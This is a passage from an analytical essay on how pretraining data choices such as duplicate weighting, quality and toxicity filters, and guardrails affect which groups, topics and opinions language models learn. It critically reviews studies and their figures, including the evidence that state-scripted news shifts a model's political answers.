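where C makes the weights add up to one and T sets how strongly the method penalises common text. With T = 1, a document with p = 0.2 gets a quarter of the weight of one with p = 0.05. In the main experiment the researchers used 20 groups and set T so that the highest weight was about ten times the lowest.

Each model had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on 40 billion tokens. Average accuracy on 12 tests was 36.78% with the original data, 37.38% with full deduplication and 38.55% with the soft method. The comparison with full deduplication is a little unfair, because the fully deduplicated dataset had also had extra cleaning. Full deduplication did better than the soft method on two tests of factual recall, Trivia QA and WebQuestions.

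The method also changes the weight of text that nobody copied. A stock argument loses weight if thousands of people independently put it in similar words, and an unusually worded page gains weight whether it is original or garbled. He and colleagues did not test how this affects the range of opinions in the text.

### Reading copied text more often

Other developers deliberately repeat text that had many copies. *K2-V2*'s developers removed the duplicates but recorded how many each document had, and used that count to decide how often the surviving copy should appear in training.

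| Copies found on the web | Readings if all copies stay | Readings after full deduplication | Readings under *K2-V2*'s weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 50 | 50 | 1 | 5 |
| 500 | 500 | 1 | 8 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 10 |

The column in favour of B would count five times, between the extremes of fifty and one. The developers chose these weights by judgement, helped by small experiments. Documents with at least one duplicate supply about 65% of the English web text in the published mix, but dividing out the weights suggests that they made up only about a third of it before weighting.

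The approach comes from TxT360, a dataset that Tang, Ranjan and colleagues (2024) built from 99 Common Crawl snapshots and 14 curated sources. They report that a version with repeated text, at over 15 trillion tokens, beat FineWeb on several key measures. The two datasets differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that the repetition was responsible.

What the test measures also depends on whether documents were repeated before or after sampling. In *Upsampling experiment details*, a question on the dataset's public forum, egor-pakhomov asked how the team arrived at the 1.5 trillion tokens it compared with FineWeb. The team could have repeated documents first and then sampled from the enlarged corpus, in which case few documents would appear several times in the sample. Or it could have drawn a smaller sample first and then repeated its documents. The first method mostly tests whether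 copied documents are better than uncopied ones, and the second also tests whether training on them repeatedly helps.

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, found that training up to ten times on a strictly filtered dataset can work better than training once on the dataset ten times larger that it came from, if developers adjust the training method. Developers therefore have a good reason to train a model ten times on the tenth of the web that the filter favours and leave out the rest. Any bias in the filter then has a much larger effect on the training text.

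### Is repetition a sign of quality?

Repetition may be a sign of quality, since somebody has to decide to repost an article or keep a page online for years. Nijkamp and colleagues found in their experiments that documents with more copies were often better, though they concede that formal evidence in the literature is limited. *K2-V2*'s mix also suggests a link. Its developers ran a separate quality filter that did not consider how many copies a document had. After dividing out the weights, about half the text that passed this filter came from documents with duplicates, compared with about a quarter of the text that failed it.

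But copies have many causes. *K2-V2* reports that small groups of near-duplicates are often successive versions of one page, such as a staff list updated every year. Groups of 1,000 or more usually contain disclaimers or terms and conditions. The scheme gives the largest groups its highest weight, even though such text is not the best writing on the web. This does little damage, since documents with more than 1,000 copies supply less than 0.01% of the training mix.

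A larger problem is that Common Crawl creates many of the copies itself by saving the same page repeatedly. Liu, Tan and colleagues list this as one source of duplicates, along with reposted articles and standard templates. A page on the council's well-linked site might appear unchanged in 50 snapshots and get a weight of 5, while a page on the drivers' forum might appear in only one and get a weight of 1, even if both were online equally long and nobody copied either. In such cases the number of copies partly reflects how well linked a site is, so links are counted twice.

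Salesforce handles repetition better in xGen-small. Its developers keep separate counts of the snapshots and the domains in which a document appears, which distinguishes a page that lasted from one that other sites reposted. They also keep several variants of each document, so that repeating it does not repeat its exact wording. They criticise the common practice of leaving deduplication unfinished, because it gives copied text extra weight that nobody openly chose and can inflate a dataset's benchmark results.

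On balance, the number of copies of a text seems to be a weak but real sign of its quality, if "quality" means how much the text helps a model do well on standard tests. It is much worse evidence of what people believe, since fifty newspapers may carry the same column only because they share an owner or subscribe to the same news agency.

### What commercial developers keep secret

These methods are public because the developers of open models published them. The leading commercial developers reveal far less. Baack notes that OpenAI disclosed nothing about GPT-4's pretraining data and Meta nothing about Llama 2's, both citing competitive reasons. In late 2025, *K2-V2* still described the data behind the most advanced models as "black boxes".

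Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI may not select training text the way open projects do. They have their own crawlers, so harmonic centrality may play little part in what they collect. They may train their quality filters on Reddit votes, paid experts' ratings or something else, and they may train their models on widely copied pages repeatedly or only once. Anyone who wants to know whose writing such filters exclude has to start with the open corpora.

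## What quality filters remove

Researchers test whose writing a filter excludes by running it on text whose authors or subjects they know something about. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter OpenAI had described for GPT-3, a classifier trained to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages shared on Reddit from random web pages. They used it to score 910,000 newspaper articles from 1,410 American high schools, then compared the average scores of 968 schools with census and education data.

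Larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher, but each effect was small. With other factors held constant, the average score (out of 100) was one point higher where the share of adults with degrees was 17 percentage points higher, and also one point higher where house prices were twice as high. Together the factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Schools in Democratic-leaning counties also scored higher, but this correlation does not control for other factors and may just reflect differences between urban and rural areas.

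Subject and style affected scores far more. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9. Scores did not differ significantly between 9,900 articles from reliable news outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones.

OpenAI sampled pages according to their scores and set no fixed cut-off, so these scores are not removal rates. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) simulated removal in *AboutMe*. They found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, used that page to work out who ran each site, and took one other page as a sample of the site's writing. They then ran six quality filters and four filters that detect English. For most filters, they looked at two cases: removing the lowest-scoring 10% of pages and keeping only the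 top 10%. A filter that treated all groups equally would remove 10% of each group in the first case and keep 10% of each in the second.

| What the quality filter learned to prefer | Topic it removed most | Topic it kept most |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages | Homes (21%) | News and media (27%) |
| Reddit-linked pages | Real estate (20%) | News and media (32%) |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Blogs (21%) | News and media (28%) |
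| Wikipedia | Cleaning services (22%) | Universities and research (26%) |

The first of these filters removed 33% of home inspectors' pages at its mild setting and kept 38% of news correspondents' pages at its strict setting. Quality scores generally depended more on a site's topic than on its region or on whether it belonged to an individual or an organisation. Individuals did slightly better than organisations. A set of simple rules on length, repetition and common words removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations' pages.

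One English detector removed pages associated with East Asia 2.4 times as often as pages associated with Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages mixed languages, and others were in English but full of foreign names.

In the street dispute, the filter that favors pages Wikipedia cites would be more likely to keep a newspaper's column than a resident's blog post with the same argument.

### How style comes to count as quality

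The classifier's score depends on how common a kind of text is among the good examples compared with the web. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) points out that text can therefore score highly without being typical of the good examples, as long as it is even rarer on the web. Suppose formal reports make up 0.2% of the good examples and 0.05% of the web, while chatty reviews make up 2% and 4%. The reports score 0.2/(0.2 + 0.05) = 0.8 and the reviews 2/(2 + 4) = 0.33, although reviews are ten times as common among the good examples. Differences in dialect, register or topic between the two collections also affect the score in this way.

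Newer filters often learn from a language model's ratings of how educational a page is, but they still respond to style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same. Three educational classifiers gave the new versions higher scores. One classifier's average rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on a scale of 0 to 5, and the other two averages rose more. With the common cut-off of 3, roughly 5 to 7% of documents went from failing to passing, depending on the classifier.

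This is better evidence about style than the audits provide, because the content stayed roughly the same. Some pages may have deserved a higher score, though, because the rewriting made them clearer. The ratings that the classifiers learn from are also partly at fault. Human raters scored 100 pages, chosen partly for their large score changes, 0.77 lower on average than the language model did.

A filter can also penalise rare text without being given examples of good text. The method in *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* measures how common a document's words are across the corpus and discards documents far from the median. When the researchers added Chinese text equal to 1% of an English corpus, the filter treated nearly all of it as noise. It treated a smaller share as noise once the Chinese text passed 20%. They consider this an advantage, since a model can't learn a language from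 very little text. That is reasonable for Chinese, but a model already trained on English could probably learn an unfamiliar dialect or argument from much less text than it would need to learn a new language.

### African American Language

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 filters on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules that many Black Americans speak. The filters included language detectors, toxicity classifiers and quality filters such as the one from DataComp-LM. The researchers used an automatic classifier to pick web pages in African American Language and an equal number in what they call White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the 16 filters scored the pages in African American Language lower on average. Oddly, two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as their model of good writing.

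Deas and colleagues compared standardised average scores, which don't show how many pages each filter would remove. The pages in African American Language were also about a third shorter on average, and filters often score longer text higher, so length may explain some of the difference.

A more serious problem is that the automatic classifier made many mistakes. Three speakers of African American Language checked a sample of the C4 texts it had labelled as their dialect. Where the classifier was at least 80% confident, the cut-off used in the filter test, they found features of the dialect in fewer than a third of the texts. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and rappers' names. If the pages in the filter test were similar, some filters may have been giving low scores to junk text rather than to the dialect.

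In a second test, the researchers used text that they could more reliably identify as African American Language. Eleven of the 16 filters favored transcripts of speech over song lyrics and tweets. The test included no White Mainstream English, so it shows only which sources the filters favor within the dialect.

Their counts for C4 imply that its block list, which excluded every page containing a listed word, removed about 8% of all pages but 37% of those that the classifier labelled as African American Language. The labelling errors affect these rates too. Documents with that label make up just 0.07% of C4 and 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only pages that a classifier rates as educational.

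### People mentioned in the text

Other audits look at whom a text mentions. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to five samples of about 103,000 web documents each. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions of people whose gender and origin they could look up in Wikidata, a public database. Their "post-colonial" group includes ethnic minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

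| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| List of slurs | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API (toxicity) | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Quality filter based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
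| Quality filter based on Reddit-linked pages | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Most of the filters against harmful content removed text mentioning women more often than text mentioning men, but they removed little overall. The quality filters removed far more, and they removed text mentioning men more often. Topic may explain this, since the women in the samples were mostly actors and singers, and Lucy and colleagues found that filters based on Wikipedia favour film and music. Anyone who looked only at the filters against harmful content would wrongly conclude that filtering as a whole removes women more often. The method covers only people well known enough to be in Wikidata.

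In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) extended this work to general mentions of gender and regional origin. They tested four training data filters and three guardrails, which are models that check requests and answers while a language model is in use. The table shows the share of sentences each system flagged.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
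|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| List of slurs | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT (hate speech) | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama-Guard (guardrail) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

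These rates are so high because the researchers calculated them only for the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged, so they don't show how likely an ordinary sentence about a transgender person is to be removed. Stranisci and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that all the filters flag marginalised groups too often. Among the four filters, only the list of sexual words did so consistently, while the guardrails showed a clear pattern.

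The largest gap was for Central Americans. Llama-Guard flagged 95.9% of the sentences that mentioned them, compared with 26.2% for other regions. 99.3% of those sentences also contained a word from the sexual list, so many may come from pornographic sites.

Two linguistics students then judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guardrails flagged. The researchers had chosen many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them, so these percentages aren't error rates for normal use.

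### From excluded groups to excluded views

All these audits measure dialects, places, identities or topics, and hardly any measure opinions. The claim that filters remove viewpoints therefore rests mostly on the inference that removing a group's writing also removes its views.

When a filter removes a group's writing, the effect on a view the group holds depends on how much other people express it too. Suppose a group writes 10% of the text on some question, and 60% of its text supports a certain view, compared with 40% of everyone else's. Overall, 42% of the text supports the view. If a filter discards half of the group's writing, that share falls to 41%. But if nobody outside the group expresses the view, its share falls from 6% to about 3%. The loss is therefore likely to be greatest for views that come from a group's own experience, such as what disabled drivers say about getting to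 the shops after a street closes.

There is a little direct evidence about political opinions. The students wanted to keep 54 of the 500 sentences because those sentences expressed political viewpoints. One of the 54 accused the Democrats of letting in foreigners under the guise of asylum to win votes. None of the four filters flagged it, but all three guardrails did. Guardrails may therefore be more likely than toxicity filters to remove unpopular opinions. Stranisci and colleagues leave a proper test of political belief to future work.

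When one side writes more explainers than the other, a quality filter can substantially shift the balance of views. Suppose 40% of the pages supporting view B are explainers, and 10% of those supporting view C are. If a filter keeps 30% of explainers and 5% of everything else, it keeps 15% of B's pages and 7.5% of C's.

An audit could test for this directly:

1. Choose several disputes and collect texts from every side in the same formats, such as columns, letters, minutes and forum posts.
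2. Label the position and main reasons in each text, and leave out texts that take no side. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (2025) notes that an article can be about politics without supporting anyone.
3. Run each filter with the cut-off that developers really use. Compare how much of each side's text survives, and count which reasons disappear completely.
4. Rewrite all the texts in one style, keep the positions and reasons the same, and run the filters again. If the gap closes, style caused it. If it remains, the filter is reacting to the position itself or to words that go with it.

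Software could do much of the labelling. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) describes a classifier that detects positions on eight policy issues with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect). People would still need to check its labels, because its precision was 85% on environmental protection but only 69% on law and order.

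The audit would also need about 3,200 texts from each side to have an 80% chance of detecting that a filter keeps 10% of one side's texts and 8% of the other's. Researchers could easily collect that many on a national dispute, but a dispute over one town's main street won't produce enough.

### Quality or variety

The main argument for filtering is that it improves models. Nait Saada and colleagues trained small models (350 million parameters) on web text and found that stricter filtering generally improved their answers to school science questions. Yet the stricter filters often made the models worse at predicting the good examples themselves. The researchers conclude that filters help mainly by removing bad pages. Much of the discarded text is of little use. When Lucy and colleagues looked at pages from heavily filtered topics, they found lists of product names and specifications. But they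 also cite a 2021 experiment by Gao in which discarding too much text made a model worse.

Quality filters are a poor way to remove abuse. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples, two of them removed less of the material flagged by harm filters than deleting the same number of sentences at random would have. The filter based on Wikipedia removed 15% of all sentences but less than 10% of the flagged ones, and the filter based on Reddit-linked pages removed 45% of all sentences but only 31% of the flagged ones.

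Some of the benchmark gains may also come from models having seen the test answers in training. *Gaperon* (2025), which documents a set of English and French models, tested four classifiers by hiding benchmark questions in a large collection of documents and checking how highly each classifier ranked them. It argues that DataComp-LM's classifier would increase the share of leaked test questions in the training text.

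Developers can instead select for variety. One way is leverage score sampling, which looks for documents unlike those it has already chosen. The version in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* first turns each document into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. If z is the list for a new document and the rows of X are the lists for the n documents already chosen, the new document's score is

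zᵀ(XᵀX/n + λI)⁻¹z,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable. Suppose there are only two kinds of document, explainers and minutes, that the numbers separate perfectly, and that 90% of the documents chosen so far are explainers. Ignoring λ, another explainer scores 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and a set of minutes scores 1/0.1, or 10. The method takes the minutes, updates X and continues until it has enough text.

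The researchers compared this method with DataComp-LM's quality filter. They used each to select 40% of a set of web pages, then trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 60 billion tokens from each selection.

| How the pages were chosen | Average accuracy on seven language tests | Error on computer code (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 47.66% | 2.73 |
| Leverage score sampling | 48.91% | 2.56 |
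| Quality filter | 50.21% | 2.67 |

The quality filter improved scores on the language tests about twice as much as leverage sampling did, which supports filtering. It did worse on code, and the gap narrowed but remained when the researchers raised code to 30% of the training text. This fits the idea that a filter neglects subjects that are rare in its examples of good text. The best compromise may be to use both methods. For instance, filtering web pages for quality and selecting code for variety gave good results on both language and code.

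None of these tests rewards a model for knowing what a town's drivers think. Leverage sampling might not help either, because its scores mostly reflect subject and style. Two columns about closing the same street, one for and one against, could look almost identical by those measures, so the method might skip whichever came second. It would be more likely to keep the drivers' minutes, but because of their format rather than the opinions in them.

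## What models learn from popular text

Crawlers, filters and repetition determine how often a name or an argument appears in a model's training text. Researchers need access to public training text to check directly whether that frequency carries over into the model's answers. Names are the easiest to check because software can count them.

### Famous names

Mozafari and colleagues indexed the complete 7.4-trillion-token training text of the Olmo 3 models to look up how often any phrase occurs in it. They drew names at random from Wikidata in five categories (people, places, organisations, artworks and products) and had GPT-4.1 discard ambiguous aliases, such as "us" for the United States. In each category they kept the 200 names with the lowest exposure and the 200 with the highest, for a total of 2,000.

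They then asked two Olmo models how popular each name is. In one test, the model rated a name from 0 to 1,000. In the other, it picked the more popular of two names, and the researchers used its choices to rank the names with the Bradley–Terry model. This standard method gives each name a strength s and assumes name i is picked over name j with probability s_i/(s_i + s_j). For comparison, they used Wikipedia page views from July 2015 to the end of 2024, when the training text stops.

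| Measure of popularity | Rank correlation with exposure, all names | Rare names only | Common names only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| 7B model, pairs | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
| 32B model, ratings | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
| 32B model, pairs | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |

The figures for all names look better than they should, because the researchers left out every name with middling exposure. A measure that separated rare names from common ones but ordered each group at random would score 0.75. The other two columns are more informative. The larger model's ranking follows exposure moderately well among common names and weakly among rare ones. In both groups, it follows exposure more closely than page views do.

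Mozafari and colleagues conclude that model judgments follow exposure more closely than they follow Wikipedia popularity. This may be true, but their table can't establish it, because it compares each measure only with exposure and never compares model judgments with Wikipedia popularity. Across the full set of names, exposure correlates at 0.795 with model judgments and at 0.755 with Wikipedia popularity. The correlation between model judgments and Wikipedia popularity could therefore be anywhere from about 0.2 to almost 1, and the conclusion would be wrong for this set if it were above 0.795. The best hint that the models picked up frequency in the text rather than general fame comes from the rare names, where page views barely correlate with exposure but model judgments still correlate with it slightly.

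### Popular wrong answers

It is harmless for a model to learn which of two queens is more famous, unless fame affects which one it gives as the answer to a question. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested for this effect in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, using 12,210 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers to each question, and the researchers used Wikipedia page views to choose among them. They built six versions of each question, with the same right answer in all but one. In a typical failure, the model DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois over the correct and less famous Marie de' Medici.

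The main result comes from the version in which all three wrong options are more popular than the right one. The researchers measured the correlation between whether a model's choice was correct and how popular that choice was. The average correlation within each family of open models ranged from −0.76 to −0.95.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the right answer is always the least popular of the four options, which builds in a negative correlation between an answer's popularity and its correctness. Suppose the right answer always has a popularity of 0.2 and the wrong ones have 0.6, 0.8 and 1. A program that picks at random would get a correlation of −0.77, which is inside the reported range. A program that picks the least popular wrong option whenever it makes a mistake would get −1. The researchers also report that, on questions the models could answer without seeing any options,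 99.8% of mistakes went to an option more popular than the truth, but every wrong option was more popular than the truth.

The models' wrong answers are better evidence of whether they favour famous names. On questions from MuSiQue, a dataset where each answer requires combining several facts, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose the correct option 31.1% of the time, one of the two most popular wrong options 66.0% of the time, and the least popular wrong option 2.9% of the time. About 96% of its mistakes therefore went to the two more popular wrong options, compared with two thirds if it had no preference. The published figures for four other models give 94 or 95%. The pull towards famous names therefore seems real, provided that the famous options were not also more plausible. GPT-4o's own plausibility scores correlated only weakly with page views (0.19 to 0.23).

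The effect on accuracy is much smaller, as the percentages of correct answers on the MuSiQue questions show:

| Wrong options | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 44.9 | 41.0 | 31.2 | 29.3 |
| All more popular than the right answer | 45.5 | 42.0 | 31.1 | 33.6 |
| One very popular, two moderately popular | 40.3 | 34.8 | 27.3 | 26.1 |
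| All less popular than the right answer | 44.9 | 41.8 | 30.9 | 31.0 |
| "None of the above" is correct | 23.2 | 3.2 | 68.6 | 6.5 |

Using famous names as the wrong options barely changed accuracy overall, and it improved Gemma's. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that a world-famous name with no connection to the question is easy to rule out. But including one famous name among moderately known ones lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points. The version with less popular wrong options is a weak control, because the researchers used random options whenever they couldn't find enough obscure ones, and many of the right answers were also obscure.

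When "none of the above" was correct, the models chose it only 11% of the time. They chose the most popular name 34% of the time, and the other two names shared the remaining 55%, or about 27% each. The main problem is therefore that most models hardly ever choose "none of the above", though the researchers see the result as a preference for popular names.

When given less popular wrong options, models correctly answered about 29% of the questions they had missed with popular ones. The researchers take this as proof that the models often knew the answer, but random guessing would get 25% of those questions right on the second attempt.

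Three older commercial models lost more accuracy than the small ones when the wrong options became popular: Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 65.1% to 58.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.8% to 55.4% and o1-mini from 70.1% to 64.5%. However, the paper's figures are inconsistent. It also reports that Claude chose one of the two most popular options 50.5% of the time. Neither option can be correct in this version, so 58.7% and 50.5% should not add up to more than 100%.

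Abdallah and colleagues also offer a correction that lowers the probability of popular options before the model answers. When every wrong option was more popular than the right one, it raised accuracy by an average of 27.6 points across eight models. But always picking the least popular option would score 100% on those questions without any knowledge. When the wrong options were less popular, the correction raised accuracy by 2.2 points, which at least suggests that it does little damage.

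### How frequent tokens gain weight

In principle, pretraining should reproduce the frequencies in the text without exaggerating them. In *LLM Biases*, Han, Hu and Zhang (2026) offer a theory of how exaggeration could still arise. They study recommender systems built on the transformer, the design language models also use. Their theory concerns attention, which sets how much weight the model gives each earlier token when it predicts the next one.

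Attention gives every earlier token a relevance score z and a weight proportional to e^z. If a token h occurs n_h times in the earlier text, its occurrences together receive a share of

n_h e^(z_h) / Σ n_k e^(z_k),

where the sum runs over all the different tokens k. With equal scores, each token gets a share in proportion to its count. If "bus" occurs six times and "tram" twice, the split is 75 to 25%. If "bus" has a score 0.7 higher, its weight relative to "tram" doubles, since e^0.7 is about 2, and the split becomes 86 to 14%. A modest lead in score becomes a large lead in weight.

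The lead in score comes from the early steps of training. Each training example moves a token's internal representation, a list of numbers, towards the contexts in which that token is the right prediction and away from the others. At the start, the average movement for token h is proportional to

p_h (w_h − w̄),

where p_h is the token's frequency, w_h is the average context in which it is the right prediction, and w̄ is the average of all contexts. Frequent tokens therefore learn what is distinctive about their contexts sooner. When a new sentence fits "bus" and "tram" equally well, "bus" has the higher score simply because the model has had more practice with it. Han and colleagues prove a lower bound on the resulting exaggeration. For a context like this one, it grows exponentially with the difference between the two frequencies, apart from a correction for later training.

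The proof depends on the assumption that rare tokens don't catch up completely, although they could if training went on long enough. Han and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that developers usually stop training when the average error no longer improves much, and rare tokens contribute little to that average. They cite earlier work in which early advantages persisted, but concede that a general proof would be difficult.

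The theory also covers only a single attention unit and replaces the normal training goal with a simpler one that rewards the unit for putting weight on the right token. A real model has many such units in many layers, and the rest of the model may strengthen or weaken the effect. So the theory describes one way popularity can grow during training but doesn't predict by how much. It also applies to tokens, not viewpoints, and people can express a rare opinion in very common words.

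### Opinions in the text and in the answers

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models' opinions follow those of the public or those in training text, using 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion and voting rights. An existing survey had asked at least 1,500 Americans about each ruling. The researchers searched five training corpora for documents about each case and had Llama 3 70B score every document from 1 (strongly against the ruling) to 5 (strongly in favour). They also put the survey's questions to eight models, 30 times each.

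The exact training corpus was available for only two of the eight models, both early versions of Olmo. Their answers correlated with the opinions in their training text at 0.63 and 0.57. Most of the eight models showed no significant correlation with public opinion. The exceptions were Llama 3 70B, whose answers correlated with Democrats' opinions at 0.48, and T0, an older model, whose answers correlated with the opinions of the public as a whole. A model trained on the street thread would likewise follow the comments more closely than the headcount.

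The evidence is suggestive but limited. It covers only 32 cases, and Llama's scores agreed only moderately well with human scores on the 80 documents that the researchers checked (a rank correlation of 0.68). Six of the eight models also significantly matched three of the corpora, whether or not their developers had used those corpora. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because the corpora lean the same way.

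*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* sampled documents from six datasets used to train the models Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and classified them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral with two language models. On average, it found 3.16 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one.

That average combines pretraining data with later training data, where the ratio was much higher. The ratio ranged from 1.66 to 2.55 in the four pretraining datasets, but it was 6.28 in the sample answers that Olmo 3's developers used for fine-tuning and 4.46 in the answer pairs for preference training. Preference training can also narrow a model's range of answers in other ways. Only about 5.4% of the pretraining documents leaned left or right. The true ratios may be somewhat higher, because on a test set of news articles the classifier found 75% of the right-leaning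 ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones.

A two-to-one ratio doesn't mean that twice as many people hold left-leaning views. People on the left may write more, or publish more often on sites that crawlers reach and filters keep. The researchers don't argue that developers should aim for equal numbers.

They then compared the text with the models on eight policy issues, such as migration and environmental protection. If S documents support a policy and O oppose it, the dataset's stance is

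(S − O) / (S + O),

so 85 documents for and 15 against give 0.7. To measure the models' stances, they used 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. Each model answered every statement 2,160 times in 72 different wordings. Across seven pairs of a model and a dataset, the average correlation between the two sets of stances was 0.88. The lowest was 0.66, for Pythia, which often failed to give a valid answer, and the highest was 0.96, for Olmo 3 after fine-tuning.

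Each correlation is based on only eight points, so the plausible range for Falcon's 0.88 runs from 0.46 to 0.98. The correlations also reflect the pattern of stances but not their size. If the text scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on three issues and the model scores 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the correlation is perfect, although the model is far more one-sided than the text.

The four pretraining datasets also resemble each other closely, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model would match a dataset it had never seen almost as well as the one it was trained on. A language model, GPT-5.4 mini, labelled the documents, and any leaning it shares with the tested models could raise the correlation between models and datasets. The paper calls its correlations "associative rather than causal".

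### Changing the text

To find out whether training text causes a model's opinions, researchers have to change the text and see whether the opinions change. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with Chinese state media in *State media control influences large language models*. China's Publicity Department writes scripts that many newspapers print, so one author's text can get as much exposure as the work of hundreds.

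The researchers first searched CulturaX, an open corpus derived from Common Crawl, and found that 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with scripted articles or with news from a government-backed app. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24% for some search terms. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so the wording had spread well beyond its source.

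For the experiment, they took Llama 2 13b, a model with little Chinese in its training text, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- news that the government had scripted
- state-controlled news without a script, on the same topics and dates
- random web pages from CulturaX, without any documents from the other two sets.

They then gave each model standard training in English and asked it 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system. After only 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. The other two sets also made answers more favourable, but less so. After 64,000 documents, training on scripted news produced the answer that China is not an autocracy, while training on random pages produced the answer that it is.

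This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers chose the text themselves and the comparison with unscripted news rules out topic as the whole explanation. It shows that exposure can change the opinions a model expresses. So little text was probably enough because the model had been trained on little else in Chinese, whereas 6,400 columns about American abortion law would have to compete with far more existing text. Waight and colleagues caution that they don't know how closely their procedure resembles commercial training. They also didn't test whether a hundred copies of one article have the same effect as a hundred different articles, which would matter to a developer deciding how strictly to remove duplicates.

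### Training on viral tweets

These studies all concern how often something appears in the text. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, instead studied how training on posts that attracted a lot of engagement affects a model's abilities.

The researchers started with a million public Twitter posts from 2021 to 2023 and counted each post's reactions (likes, retweets, replies and quotes). Their "junk" set contained posts of fewer than 30 tokens with more than 500 reactions, which put them in the top 3% for popularity. Their control set contained posts of more than 100 tokens with no reactions. Such posts are scarce, so each set came to only about 1.22 million tokens. In a separate test, they had GPT-4o mini sort posts by content instead of engagement, counting clickbait and conspiracy theories as junk. Its labels agreed with those of three graduate students 76% of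 the time.

The four models were Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen3 4B, all already trained to follow instructions. Each continued its pretraining on one of the sets and then trained on 5,000 sample instructions and answers. Across the four models, the short, popular posts harmed reasoning, the handling of long documents and safety more than the control posts did.

The researchers also trained Llama on mixtures of the two sets. In this table, the reasoning test is ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that the model answers step by step. The long-text test is RULER, in which the model must find and combine details in a long document. The last column is a risk score for following harmful instructions, where lower is better.

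| Share of junk posts | Reasoning | Long texts | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |
| Original model | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |

The damage grew with the share of junk, but training data that was one-fifth junk did almost no damage. Even training on the control posts made the model worse than the original, so tweets of either kind seem to be poor training material for it. When GPT-4o mini selected the junk by content, the reasoning score stayed at about 77 until the junk share reached 100%, then fell to 67.7.

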